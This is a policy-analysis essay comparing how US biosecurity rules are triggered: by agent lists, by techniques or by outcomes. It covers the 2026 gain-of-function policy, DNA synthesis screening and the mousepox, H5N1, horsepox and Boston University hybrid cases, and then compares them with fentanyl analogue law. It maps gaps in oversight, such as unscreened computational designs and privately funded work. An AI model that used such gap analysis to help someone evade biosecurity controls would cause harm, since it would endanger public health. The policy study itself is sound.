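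The policy is also unclear about how benefits count. According to its opening section, the benefits of some research clearly don't outweigh the risks, and nobody should do that research under any circumstances. But under a footnote to the definition, readers are to weigh the research's possible contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the harm to society. If this weighing is part of the definition, a useful enough project isn't DGOF; otherwise, the project stays banned however useful it is. People may also still develop "essential medical products", a term the policy doesn't define.

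### What it bans and what it sends to review

Whether a project is banned or reviewed depends mostly on how likely a listed outcome is. The policy bars federal funding for research that seeks a listed outcome, achieves one, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. Research that "could potentially result" in a listed outcome counts as "potential DGOF". An agency may fund it after a single national review body has examined it and made a recommendation.

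The drafters leave "substantial risk" undefined. They define "has the potential" as a judgement that relevant experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and they exclude results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. However, the definition of potential DGOF uses "could potentially result" instead. The drafters probably meant the same thing, but a lawyer could argue that the two phrases set different thresholds.

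If specialists put the chance that an experiment will make a virus spread more easily at one in 10,000, the project probably needs no review. If they put it at one in two, the government would presumably refuse to fund it. A chance of one in 20 is surely more than trivial, but it may or may not be "substantial", and whether the scientist faces a review or a ban depends on that word. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

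The review is meant only to make sure that the project doesn't meet the definition of DGOF. Researchers and their institution have to submit an assessment of risks and benefits, with a plan that includes any changes to the experiments. The text contradicts itself on potential DGOF. The table of covered research permits it after review, but the definition of the plan rules out using the plan to allow either DGOF or potential DGOF. Perhaps officials expect every approved project to be changed until it no longer counts as potential DGOF.

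A project can also change category after it starts. If the work may meet the DGOF definition, the lead scientist has to stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report an unanticipated result can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding, a severe penalty given that nobody may have measured the change.

The policy requires every applicant for federal life-science funding to state in writing whether the project meets its definitions. Each year the national body may audit a random sample of up to a quarter of the negative answers, which could show how often scientists fail to identify risky work.

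### What the 2026 policy still names

The policy still names some organisms and methods. A footnote to the outcome on harm includes the creation of mirror organisms, which are microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made one. The drafters may have added the footnote because the outcomes mostly concern changes to existing agents, and a reviewer might reasonably wonder whether someone can "enhance" an organism that has never existed. Naming a few special cases in an outcome-based definition settles that question.

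The policy exempts purely computational research from its prohibitions because of the method used, even when the research produces designs for novel biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent. The argument for drawing the line there is that a computer design may not work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) makes this point about AI-generated designs, which someone has to build and test before anyone knows whether they are useful or dangerous. But a design that did work would be dangerous knowledge before anyone built it, and the policy's definition of harm includes information hazards. The White House science office is to convene a group of agencies to monitor the field.

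For foreign research, the policy restricts funding according to where the work is done or who does it, regardless of what it might produce. Officials are to keep lists of countries, institutions and individuals of concern, and federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a listed country. Life-science research includes any study of living organisms, so the ban would cover a survey of frogs.

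The select agent regulations and export controls also stay in force. A laboratory that holds a listed organism must still register, and a company that wants to ship one abroad may still need a licence. The government is therefore moving away from lists when it decides which experiments to fund, but it still uses them to control possession and export, where even their critics think they work well.

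### NIH's draft biosafety policy

NIH has meanwhile proposed to replace its fifty-year-old trigger. In August 2026 it published a draft, in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), that would supersede the Guidelines and cover laboratory research with "biohazards". A project would qualify if it posed a known or potential risk to human health and involved any of these:

- natural bacteria, viruses, fungi or parasites that cause disease in people;
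- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants;
- toxins, prions and similar proteins;
- cells or organisms, again excluding plants, that contain any of the above.

This policy would tie the rules more closely to the danger. It would cover the scientist who repeatedly grows a natural human pathogen without splicing anything, and it might exempt the student with the jellyfish gene if nobody could see a risk to human health.

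The draft is still mostly a list of materials, and genetic modification is still on it. A list makes sense for a biosafety rule, which is meant to prevent laboratory accidents, because a project needs safe handling whether or not its result would be alarming. A committee can require gloves and a sealed cabinet for a known pathogen without predicting what the experiment will find. The draft leaves out microbes that threaten only livestock or crops, since every covered project must involve a risk to people.

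The draft would also move the classification of organisms into risk groups from an appendix to the Guidelines to separate supporting material, which NIH could presumably revise more easily. NIH has asked whether the risk groups are still a useful starting point, particularly for organisms being modified. According to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, NIH also proposes a centre to analyse data on biosafety incidents. Accidents are hard to count because records are scattered, and the centre might begin to fix that.

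The draft isn't in force. NIH took comments until October 19, 2026, and a final version would take effect six months after publication, so the existing Guidelines apply until at least April 2027.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often order genes from companies, so the government can also trigger oversight when an order is placed. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of these orders to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private organisations took the first steps to prevent misuse. Under government guidance issued in 2010, suppliers compared each ordered sequence with those of organisms on the official lists of regulated agents.

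In the Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the health department called for a move from "relying solely on lists" to assessing other sequences as well. It used the term "sequences of concern" for those that may contribute to disease or other harm when someone puts them into a new genetic setting. This trigger is based on function, since it depends on what a sequence may do and not only on which organism it came from.

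A 2024 federal framework at first covered a sequence only if its closest match belonged to a listed agent, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A wider definition, which included any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever its source, was due to take effect on October 13, 2026. The White House replaced the framework on November 5.

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check both their customers and the sequences. New machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. The policy is due to take full effect in October 2027.

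It isn't yet settled whether the US DNA screening policy will be triggered by a listed organism or by a sequence's function. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will maintain "the list and algorithm" that determine which sequences are of concern, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. That wording would allow an algorithm that flags a harmful function in a sequence from any source, or one that mainly looks for relatives of listed agents. Matching orders by their similarity to known sequences is incomplete, which is one reason CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends developing screening that goes beyond lists of regulated agents.

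Leaving the details to NIST lets a technical agency update an algorithm without asking the White House for a new policy. But it also leaves a decision about what counts as dangerous to an agency whose duties under the policy depend on available funding.

However NIST defines the sequences, the policy still depends on a technique, because it applies to synthesised DNA. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report (王, 2026), Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, points out that there are many other ways to alter DNA. She regards screening as necessary but as one measure among many. The limit seems fair for a check on purchases, since a supplier can screen only what people order. Officials would run into trouble if they treated screening as a substitute for reviewing experiments.

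### Four projects under every text

The differences between the texts are easier to see when each is applied to the same projects. Suppose a US university seeks money from the health department for four projects. In the first three, researchers set out to make a pathogen spread much more easily among people, and the result could cause a serious epidemic. The first project uses genetic engineering on a listed agent. The second uses repeated growth and selection on the same agent. The third uses genetic engineering on an agent that already causes disease in people but is not on any list. In the fourth, the researchers only design such a pathogen on a computer.

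| Text | Listed agent, genetic engineering | Listed agent, growth and selection | Unlisted agent, genetic engineering | Computer design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Select agent regulations | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Fink report, 2004 (advice only) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
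| P3CO, 2017 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 2024 policy (never put into practice) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Oversight encouraged, not required |
| Executive Order 14292, 2025 | Funding suspended | Funding suspended | Funding suspended | Unclear |
| July 2026 policy | Funding banned | Funding banned | Funding banned | Not banned |
| NIH draft, August 2026 | Would be covered | Would be covered | Would be covered | Not covered |
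| DNA-order policy, November 2026 | Any DNA order screened | No DNA order to screen | Any DNA order screened, but NIST decides what to flag | No DNA order to screen |

The NIH Guidelines and the DNA-order policy are the only US rules whose coverage of an experiment depends on the method used. Critics are therefore right that the Guidelines miss dangerous work done by an unlisted technique, but this criticism has little force against the other US policies, which have applied regardless of technique since 2012.

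Whether the DURC policies and the select agent regulations cover an experiment can depend on the organism alone. For about a decade this was the more important gap, though P3CO closed part of it. The health department could review a project under P3CO if an unlisted human pathogen was likely to become capable of causing a pandemic, even though the DURC policies didn't apply.

Of these four projects, the 2026 policy covers only those that P3CO also covered, but it bans them instead of sending them to a review that might end in approval. The 2026 policy does reach other projects that the earlier policies missed, such as one expected to make an unlisted crop fungus resistant to the treatments farmers use. Neither the DURC policies nor P3CO would cover that project, because the fungus isn't one of the 15 agents and can't cause a human pandemic. The 2026 policy would cover it if the damage to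 agriculture could be serious. This breadth also brings in many projects that nobody worried about before, and reviewers have to use the consequence clause to sort them out.

Nearly all the rules leave out designs made on a computer because their definitions require work with an actual organism or molecule. The government relies on catching a design later, when a scientist applies for funding to build it or orders the DNA. The Congressional Research Service notes that the new screening policy imposes duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of the design software.

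Those later checks depend on federal funding, as do most of the answers in the table. If a private company with no federal money proposed the same four projects, only the select agent regulations would apply, and only to the two projects that use a listed agent. The July policy only encourages such a company to adopt equivalent oversight, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would require a new law.

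## Experiments that fell outside the rules or surprised their authors

People who want outcome-based definitions usually cite a handful of famous experiments. These experiments show that agent lists miss things, but they give only limited support to outcome tests, because in several cases people disagreed about what the outcome was even after the work was finished.

### Mousepox

An Australian team trying to control mouse numbers altered the mousepox virus in the hope that it would work as a contraceptive vaccine. The change accidentally made the virus more lethal, and it killed even mice vaccinated against ordinary mousepox. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains the worry that someone might make the same change to smallpox, a related virus, and produce a form that escapes the smallpox vaccine.

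According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*, the biosafety committee of CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, and the government's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Committee both reviewed the project beforehand. The second committee, as its name suggests, oversaw a technique, so a technique-based trigger did bring the project to reviewers. The committees asked about risks to people and the environment and raised no issues beyond routine containment. A list of dangerous human pathogens would not have covered the project, because mousepox is a disease of mice.

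The mousepox researchers had told the committees that a lethal virus might result, although writers often cite their experiment to show that nobody can review an outcome that nobody foresees. The researchers thought a lethal virus unlikely because the mice in earlier tests had been genetically resistant. One of them, Ron Jackson, later pointed out that four earlier papers had described similar effects in poxviruses. People seem not to have expected the virus to kill vaccinated mice as well.

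An outcome test would therefore have covered the project only if its threshold was low enough. The 2012 US policy covered results that people could reasonably expect, which probably excludes one that the researchers themselves called unlikely. The 2026 policy's threshold of "non-trivial likelihood" might include it. A reviewer would also have had to consider the implications for smallpox, since a deadlier mousepox mainly threatens mice.

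Despite these complications, a committee can't weigh a danger that nobody has thought of, whichever trigger led to the review.

### A duty to stop and report

The usual reply is that researchers who get an alarming result should stop and tell somebody. In an interview with Parry (2002), in *Bioresearchers*, Alistair Ramsay, a member of the mousepox team, asked for a mechanism to handle unexpected findings. In the same article, Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological weapons, proposed four levels of oversight, the last for odd and unexpected results.

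The Australian team had to improvise, consulting colleagues and two smallpox experts. The head of CSIRO asked the government, which didn't object to publication, partly because another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. The paper came out in February 2001. A federally funded American team in the same position would now have to stop and report under the 2026 policy.

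A duty to report adds little work overall, because most projects never produce anything to report. It also doesn't require anyone to predict the result of an experiment. But the organism already exists by the time the duty applies, and the researchers have to recognise that they have a problem. This was obvious to the mousepox team because their mice were dying. Other results are easier to overlook or explain away, and a scientist who reports one may lose months of work.

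Even an explicit duty to notify a funder can fail. The Intercept (2023) reported on a US inspector general's audit of EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that used some of its NIH money to help fund coronavirus research in Wuhan. The auditors criticised NIH's monitoring and found that EcoHealth should have notified the agency immediately but did not. EcoHealth has maintained that it disclosed the relevant data in a routine progress report. If it did, nobody treated the report as a warning.

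Reports also tend to come late. The European Virus Archive (2024) observes in its guidelines for virus researchers that people often consider dual-use questions only when they are about to publish. By then the work is complete and they want it published.

### The two bird flu studies

In the bird flu experiments of 2011, by contrast, the researchers were looking for the result they got. Health officials feared that H5N1, a bird flu that had killed many of the people known to have caught it, might start to spread between people. In 2006 NIH convened a panel that called for experiments on how this might happen, and NIH then commissioned several, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam each produced a virus that passed through the air between ferrets.

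Kawaoka's laboratory worked under the select agent regulations, and a university compliance official said in Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* that Kawaoka's team did everything those rules required "and more". But no federal policy yet required a dual-use review before such work began. The NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, received the papers only in October 2011, when the experiments were over.

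The board could then discuss only publication. In December it unanimously recommended removing parts of the methods, but the government had no power to make anyone withhold them, according to the National Academies. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had announced a voluntary pause in such work. They expected it to last 60 days, but it lasted a year. The CDC page *Dual Use Research of Concern and Bird Flu* credits that pause with prompting the DURC policy of March 2012.

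An agent list would have covered both projects, since highly pathogenic bird flu was a select agent and became one of the 15 agents in the DURC policy. An outcome test would have covered them too, because both aimed to make the virus more transmissible. Technique-based definitions are supposed to miss Fouchier's project because it relied on random changes, and a rule covering only deliberate changes that create the dangerous trait would have missed it. But Undark reports that his team started with a genetically modified strain, so a rule covering any project that involves genetic modification would have covered both.

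So the H5N1 studies aren't good evidence that the wrong trigger let dangerous work through. NIH had asked for the work and knew what it was for, but had no formal review to send it to. *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) says that people had largely ignored the idea of dual use until this dispute.

The case shows why "more dangerous" is an awkward test. In Fouchier's experiment, the ferrets that caught the virus through the air became ill but none died, and the virologist Angela Rasmussen told Undark that the virus had become less virulent than the natural one. Michael Imperiale replied that nobody can assume a virus will always lose virulence as it becomes more transmissible. Fouchier's work plainly meets a definition based on transmissibility alone, but it is debatable whether it meets one that requires a virus to be both highly transmissible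 and highly virulent.

### Horsepox

A Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. The news emerged in 2017, and the team published the work in January 2018. Horsepox is related to smallpox and has probably disappeared from nature, but it isn't known as a serious threat to people. The American drug company Tonix supported the work because it wanted a new smallpox vaccine. Evans also wanted to end an argument about whether anyone could make a virus of this kind from scratch. His critics thought he could have warned officials without giving an example to anyone who wanted to make smallpox.

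The horsepox project fell outside the US DURC policies for three reasons. Horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents, the US government had not funded the work, and the laboratory was in Canada. The National Academies note that the policies apply abroad only to work with some US funding. Only the first reason concerns the list of agents, so a better definition would not have been enough to bring the project under review.

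Still, the list has a gap. The 2012 policy counted remaking smallpox, but not its unlisted relative, as recreating an extinct agent.

A technique-based rule would have done better here. The NIH Guidelines had covered synthetic DNA since 2013, so the same project at an American university with NIH funding would have gone to a biosafety committee. That committee would mainly have asked whether the staff could handle horsepox safely, and would probably have concluded that they could.

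An outcome test has trouble with horsepox for a different reason. The virus that the team made was no more harmful than the natural one, so a reviewer who looked only for a more dangerous organism would have found nothing. People were alarmed because the knowledge could help someone recreate smallpox. To cover the project, a definition has to count dangerous information as an outcome or name the recreation of extinct agents. The 2026 policy does both, and the second is close to a list entry.

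### The Boston University hybrid

In 2022 researchers at Boston University wanted to know why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease. They combined omicron's spike, the part of the virus that attaches to cells, with an early version of the virus. In a strain of mice very sensitive to COVID-19, the hybrid killed 80 per cent, omicron killed none and the early virus killed all, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times.

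Whether the researchers had made a more dangerous virus therefore depends on which parent the hybrid is compared with. It was much deadlier than omicron and somewhat less deadly than the original. The university compared it with the original and said there had been no gain of function, while newspapers announced a deadly new strain. An outcome-based definition that doesn't specify the comparison can't settle the question, either before or after the experiment.

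The dispute with NIH was mostly about funding. The P3CO framework applied to work that the health department was considering for funding. The university said it had paid for the experiment itself and had no duty to tell NIH, though an NIH official said the agency should have been told first. Lauer (2022), the official in charge of NIH's outside grants, then wrote to ask why the paper acknowledged five NIH grants and requested an answer within five days.

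Waters (2022), the university's research chief, replied that two of the grants had paid for laboratory equipment and were rightly listed in the paper. She said the other three should not have been listed, because the experiment neither arose directly from them nor fell within their scope. She also confirmed that the researchers had used tools developed with money from those three grants. NIH had helped to make the experiment possible, but whether a rule about pandemics applied to it depended on which grants the paper should have acknowledged.

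The university's safety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission both approved the project. The NIH Guidelines, which use the older technique-based trigger, applied even though the university funded the work itself, so in this respect they reached further than P3CO did. An outcome-based definition can describe danger better and still cover fewer experiments if the policy around it applies to fewer people. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) has argued for covering every institution that does this kind of research, with or without federal money.

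Funding doesn't explain every case. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, who had to follow P3CO, had put an omicron spike on another coronavirus and tested it in mice. The agency said the framework did not apply because "we set out to understand how the virus works". Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins center, objected that the test is whether people could anticipate a more dangerous virus. P3CO's wording supports him, since it referred to what one could reasonably anticipate. But government scientists had read an outcome test as a test of their intentions, which suggests that others will too.

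Syra Madad, a member of the biosecurity advisory board, thought the Boston experiment met the criteria for federal review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist, didn't consider it especially risky, because the virus spreading among people had already evolved well beyond the variants used. Both could be right, since a review can end in approval. But a university has to decide by itself whether to request a review, and Gillum and Vogel (2022) point out that each institution interprets the federal policies in its own way, with no standard procedure.

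### Two pathogens missing from the lists

The usual example of regulators being slow to list a dangerous agent is a form of *Bacillus cereus* that causes an anthrax-like disease. The delay was arguably longer than the six years that Millett and colleagues count. Scientists first isolated the bacterium from dying apes about a decade before it was listed, according to the rule that listed it, CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2016).

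Most of that time passed before officials formally took up the question. An advisory committee considered the bacterium in December 2015, and the listing took effect ten months later. CDC skipped the usual public comment because it thought any delay would be against the public interest. Requiring a yearly check of new discoveries against the list might have saved more time than a faster procedure for changing it.

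The gap probably did little harm, because the one American institution that CDC knew held the bacterium was already registered to hold agents in the strictest category. CDC worried that the omission might attract people who wanted to get round the regulations, but it gave no example of anyone trying. It estimated that listing would cost a laboratory that had never registered before roughly $37,000 a year, and it left some related strains off the list because the evidence did not suggest a severe threat.

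An outcome-based definition of dangerous research would not have helped with this bacterium, which arose in nature. A laboratory that only stores it in a freezer isn't doing an experiment, so there is no outcome to judge.

H2N2, the influenza strain that Millett and colleagues found missing in 2023, caused the pandemic of 1957 and stopped circulating in people in 1968. Anyone born since then is unlikely to have been exposed to it. The law requires the health department to review the select agent list at least every two years (CDC, 2024), but the latest revision, which took effect in January 2025, drew on proposals dating back to 2020. It removed five agents, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024) mentions no additions. In April 2025, a checklist from Case Western Reserve University (2025) still described H2N2 as "not controlled by the Select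 Agent Regulations".

The same checklist shows that officials had noticed the gap and put H2N2 on the longer agent list in the 2024 policy. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to replace that policy. The 2026 policy has no agent list, so it covers a federally funded attempt to make H2N2 spread more easily if the consequences could be serious enough.

Millett and colleagues may have overstated the earlier gap when they wrote that such an experiment would have needed no enhanced federal oversight. The health department could have reviewed the project under P3CO, which did not depend on a list. But P3CO applied only to pathogens likely to be highly virulent, and the 1957 virus killed only a small share of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller report that the advisory board's 2022 draft proposed extending review beyond pathogens with high death rates, partly because COVID-19 had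 done so much damage without a high death rate.

### Mirror organisms

Mirror organisms, which someone might one day build from mirror-image molecules, have no natural ancestor that could be put on a list. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and have few natural enemies. Some of them had once hoped to build one. The group thought it would take at least a decade and asked that nobody try without strong evidence that it would be safe.

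Few people have since defended making a whole mirror organism. Scientists who met in 2025 to discuss the warning argued more about how close research should be allowed to come to making one. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body is slow to break them down, and chemists who work on them don't want restrictions on mirror cells to extend to them. Some sceptics doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough food outside a laboratory, and others think the danger is too distant to justify rules now. Nobody can settle the main disagreement by experiment without making a mirror organism.

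Each step towards a mirror bacterium could pass an outcome test until somebody was close to the last one, even though the bacterium itself would be a terrible outcome. Most of the outcomes in US rules are changes to existing agents, which is presumably why the 2026 policy names mirror organisms in a footnote, but the footnote doesn't cover the steps that lead up to one. For example, a chemist making one mirror-image component for a drug isn't seeking any listed outcome, and the component is harmless.

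The NIH Guidelines might not cover the early steps either. They extend to chemically modified DNA that can pair with natural DNA, which mirror-image DNA cannot reliably do. A rule written specifically for this research could prohibit the few intermediate steps that matter most. Such a technique-based definition would work fairly well because few laboratories do this research and a narrow rule would affect little other work.

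### What famous cases leave out

The table compares three triggers, ignoring who funded the work and where it took place. The technique trigger is any use of genetic modification or synthetic DNA. The agent list consists of the 15 agents in the DURC policy. The outcome test uses the outcomes in the 2026 policy, judged by what people knew before the work began.

| Case | Technique trigger | Agent list | Outcome test |
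|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox | Caught | Missed | Doubtful, because the researchers thought the result unlikely |
| H5N1, Kawaoka | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| H5N1, Fouchier | Caught, because the starting strain was modified | Caught | Caught |
| Horsepox | Caught | Missed | Probably caught, as an extinct agent |
| Boston University hybrid | Caught | Missed | Disputed |
| Holding the anthrax-like bacterium | Missed | Missed | Missed |
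| Making H2N2 more transmissible | Depends on the method | Missed | Caught if the consequences could be serious |
| Early work towards a mirror organism | Unclear | Missed | Probably missed |

The technique trigger catches all five of the experiments that people actually did, a better record than its critics suggest. That is not a good reason to prefer it, because a rule that sent every experiment in the country to review would also catch all five. Everyone in this debate picked these cases because they were alarming, so the cases can show whether a rule misses dangerous experiments but not how often it flags harmless ones. The technique trigger also catches the student with the jellyfish gene and a large part of modern biology.

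The cases also cannot show how often any trigger fails, because they became famous through controversy, and there may be many more such experiments or hardly any. Inglesby told Zimmer and Mueller that nobody is in charge of scanning the literature and that "random events" bring particular experiments to public attention. The Boston study became a scandal after a tabloid story, while the similar one at the Food and Drug Administration had attracted little notice.

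All five experiments are also known because the researchers published them. None is known to have caused an outbreak, and there is no sign that any of the researchers chose an organism or method to avoid review. The cases show unintended gaps in the rules and disagreement about what a rule meant. Evidence of people deliberately working around a list has to come from fields where they had more to gain from doing so.

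## What happened when drug and chemical weapons law moved beyond lists

Drug dealers have far more to gain from working around a list than virologists do. A chemist can alter a banned drug slightly, keep most of its effect, and sell the new version until officials ban it too. Lawmakers responded by adding broader legal tests to their lists, so researchers can compare what dealers sold before and after. Chemical weapons law provides a different kind of evidence, because the main treaty has had both a general ban and lists since it took effect.

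### Listing drugs one at a time

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five lists called schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Before the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can permanently add a drug to a schedule, the health department has to evaluate the evidence on what it does and how people abuse it. In an emergency the DEA can list a drug temporarily on less evidence. Even a temporary listing typically took more than a year, according to DEA officials quoted in *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

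The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026) reports that a new drug lasts less than two years on average in any one country, so officials may finish listing it just as dealers are about to drop it. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026) counts 755 new psychoactive substances on the world market in 2024, including 118 that nobody had reported before. Euronews (2026) reported that laboratories in Europe found 50 new ones in 2025. Better laboratories find more drugs, so these counts don't show exactly how fast chemists invent them. Still, a health department probably couldn't evaluate 118 drugs a year.

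### The US Analogue Act

Congress tried to solve this problem in 1986 with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act, which lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as if it were in Schedule I. As GAO explains the test, they have to prove three things:

- the drug's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
- its effect is substantially similar or stronger, or the seller claimed or intended that it would be;
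- someone meant people to consume it.

In principle this removes the delay, because a new drug can be illegal on the day a chemist first makes it, but nobody knows for certain whether it is illegal until a jury decides. Each side brings chemists to argue about similarity, and there is no definitive test of the drug's effect because experimenting on people would be unethical. Justice Department officials told GAO about three prosecutions over the same substance. Juries found it to be an analogue in two of them and not in the third. Official summaries of the legal test also differ. GAO says it requires both similar structure and similar effect, while the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) says it requires only one of them. Most courts have required both.

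Sellers tried to avoid the third condition by printing "not for human consumption" on packets of drugs sold as bath salts or incense. This didn't always work, but it gave prosecutors one more claim to disprove.

Defendants have also argued that the Act is too vague to be constitutional. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado agreed, in a case where experts disagreed about how similar one drug was to listed drugs. Appeals courts have generally upheld the Act. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. The justices thought this requirement reduced the concern about vagueness. The US research policy of July 2026 has no obvious equivalent to this requirement, since a scientist can lose funding for failing to recognise a dangerous result.

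Officials from two US attorneys' offices and two drug task forces told GAO that some prosecutors avoid the Act when they can. One official said that when a case involves several drugs, prosecutors charge the dealer over one that is already listed, which can mean a lighter sentence. In fiscal year 2019, at least 143 of 194 reported cases involving fentanyl analogues also included another Schedule I drug. A test of similar effect gave the government wide legal reach, but the effort of proving each case discouraged some prosecutors from using it.

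### Class-wide control of fentanyl

Fentanyl is a synthetic painkiller, much stronger than morphine, that doctors use for severe pain. Its many chemical relatives range from harmless to far more potent than fentanyl. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put the relatives that weren't already listed into Schedule I as a class, defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. Congress kept extending the order and made it permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025.

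The class of fentanyl-related substances has thousands of members, many of which nobody has ever made. Under the US *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), the attorney general may publish a list of them. A substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't on that list, and prosecutors no longer need to prove anything about its effect.

Class-wide control is therefore based on chemical structure, not outcome. Structure is a proxy for danger, just as an organism's name is, and the class works like a very long list that nobody has to write out. The Analogue Act already had a test that considered effect, but Congress added a broader structural test because it was easier to apply.

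The numbers that GAO collected come mostly from a DEA database of drugs that police seized or bought and forensic laboratories then identified.

| Measure | Before the 2018 order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of fentanyl analogues not listed by name | 7,058 (2016–17) | 787 (2018–19) |
| The same, adding back 11 analogues that the DEA named just before the order | 7,058 (2016–17) | 5,852 (2018–19) |
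| Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, listed or not | 28,464 (2016–17) | 43,967 (2018–19) |
| New analogues identified | 26 in 25 months | 12 in 30 months |

Most of the 89 per cent fall in the first row seems to have come from reclassifying drugs that dealers were still selling. The DEA had listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the class order, and the later count leaves out 5,065 reports of them. Adding those reports back reduces the fall to about 17 per cent, though this comparison is rough because the two periods don't count exactly the same things. Reports of all analogues and related compounds, including the listed ones, rose by more than half.

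The last row is better evidence that the order worked. A class-wide ban explains why new drugs appeared less than half as often, because a chemist gains no legal advantage by inventing another member of the class. Listing old drugs by name doesn't explain that drop. None of the 12 new drugs became very common either. One analogue from the earlier period accounted for more than four times as many reports as all 12 together.

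### Whether class control caused the change

GAO didn't try to establish what caused the decline, because only two years of data on encounters were available and many other things might explain it. China, then a main source of fentanyl and related drugs, controlled the whole class in May 2019. Officials told GAO that drug prices, detection methods and police priorities could also have affected the number of encounters.

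The Chinese law's success is unclear, because US seizures of fentanyl from China began falling before it took effect. Customs officers made 352 seizures of fentanyl and its analogues from China in the 2018 fiscal year and only 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020. But monthly seizures had already dropped from 76 in December 2017 to three in May 2018, a year before the law took effect. Suppliers may have been anticipating the law or reacting to American measures. Over the same fiscal years, seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669, as gangs there made more fentanyl from imported ingredients.

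The customs data don't separate fentanyl from its analogues, but a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that deaths involving fentanyl rose in 2018 while those involving analogues fell. Fentanyl had been on the schedules for decades, so dealers seem to have cared less about gaps in the law than about what was cheap and easy to supply. The class order may well have discouraged chemists from inventing new analogues, but there is little sign that it made the drug supply safer. More than 50,000 Americans died with synthetic opioids other than methadone in their bodies in the year to July 2020.

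### From fentanyls to nitazenes and orphines

Dealers can also switch to drugs outside a controlled class. Nitazenes are another family of potent synthetic opioids, with a different structure, so no definition based on fentanyl's structure covers them. UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026) dates the first report of a newly emerging nitazene to 2019, the year of China's fentanyl law. By February 2026, laboratories in at least 37 countries had found nitazenes, and UNODC had received reports of 34 different ones.

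Nitazenes became a serious problem in Europe. Ten countries detected more than 50,000 nitazene tablets in 2024, compared with 380 in 2022, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the European Union's drugs agency. Nitazenes played a part in 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times the previous year's number, Reuters reported.

China then banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. Detections of a third family, the orphines, rose afterwards, a pattern UNODC (2026) regards as consistent with "adaptive substitution". Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD, 2026) reports that suppliers are exploring orphines as alternatives to fentanyls and nitazenes because those two families are increasingly coming under international control.

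The timing does not fully fit this account. The most common orphine had been spreading since 2024, before China's ban on nitazenes, and the first of the new orphines appeared as early as 2019. Drink and Drugs News' *NPS still being detected in Europe* reports that the Chinese ban is "possibly" redirecting the market. The Taliban's 2022 ban on growing opium poppies may also have made synthetic substitutes for heroin more attractive. The bans probably affected what chemists chose to make, but nobody has separated that effect from other influences.

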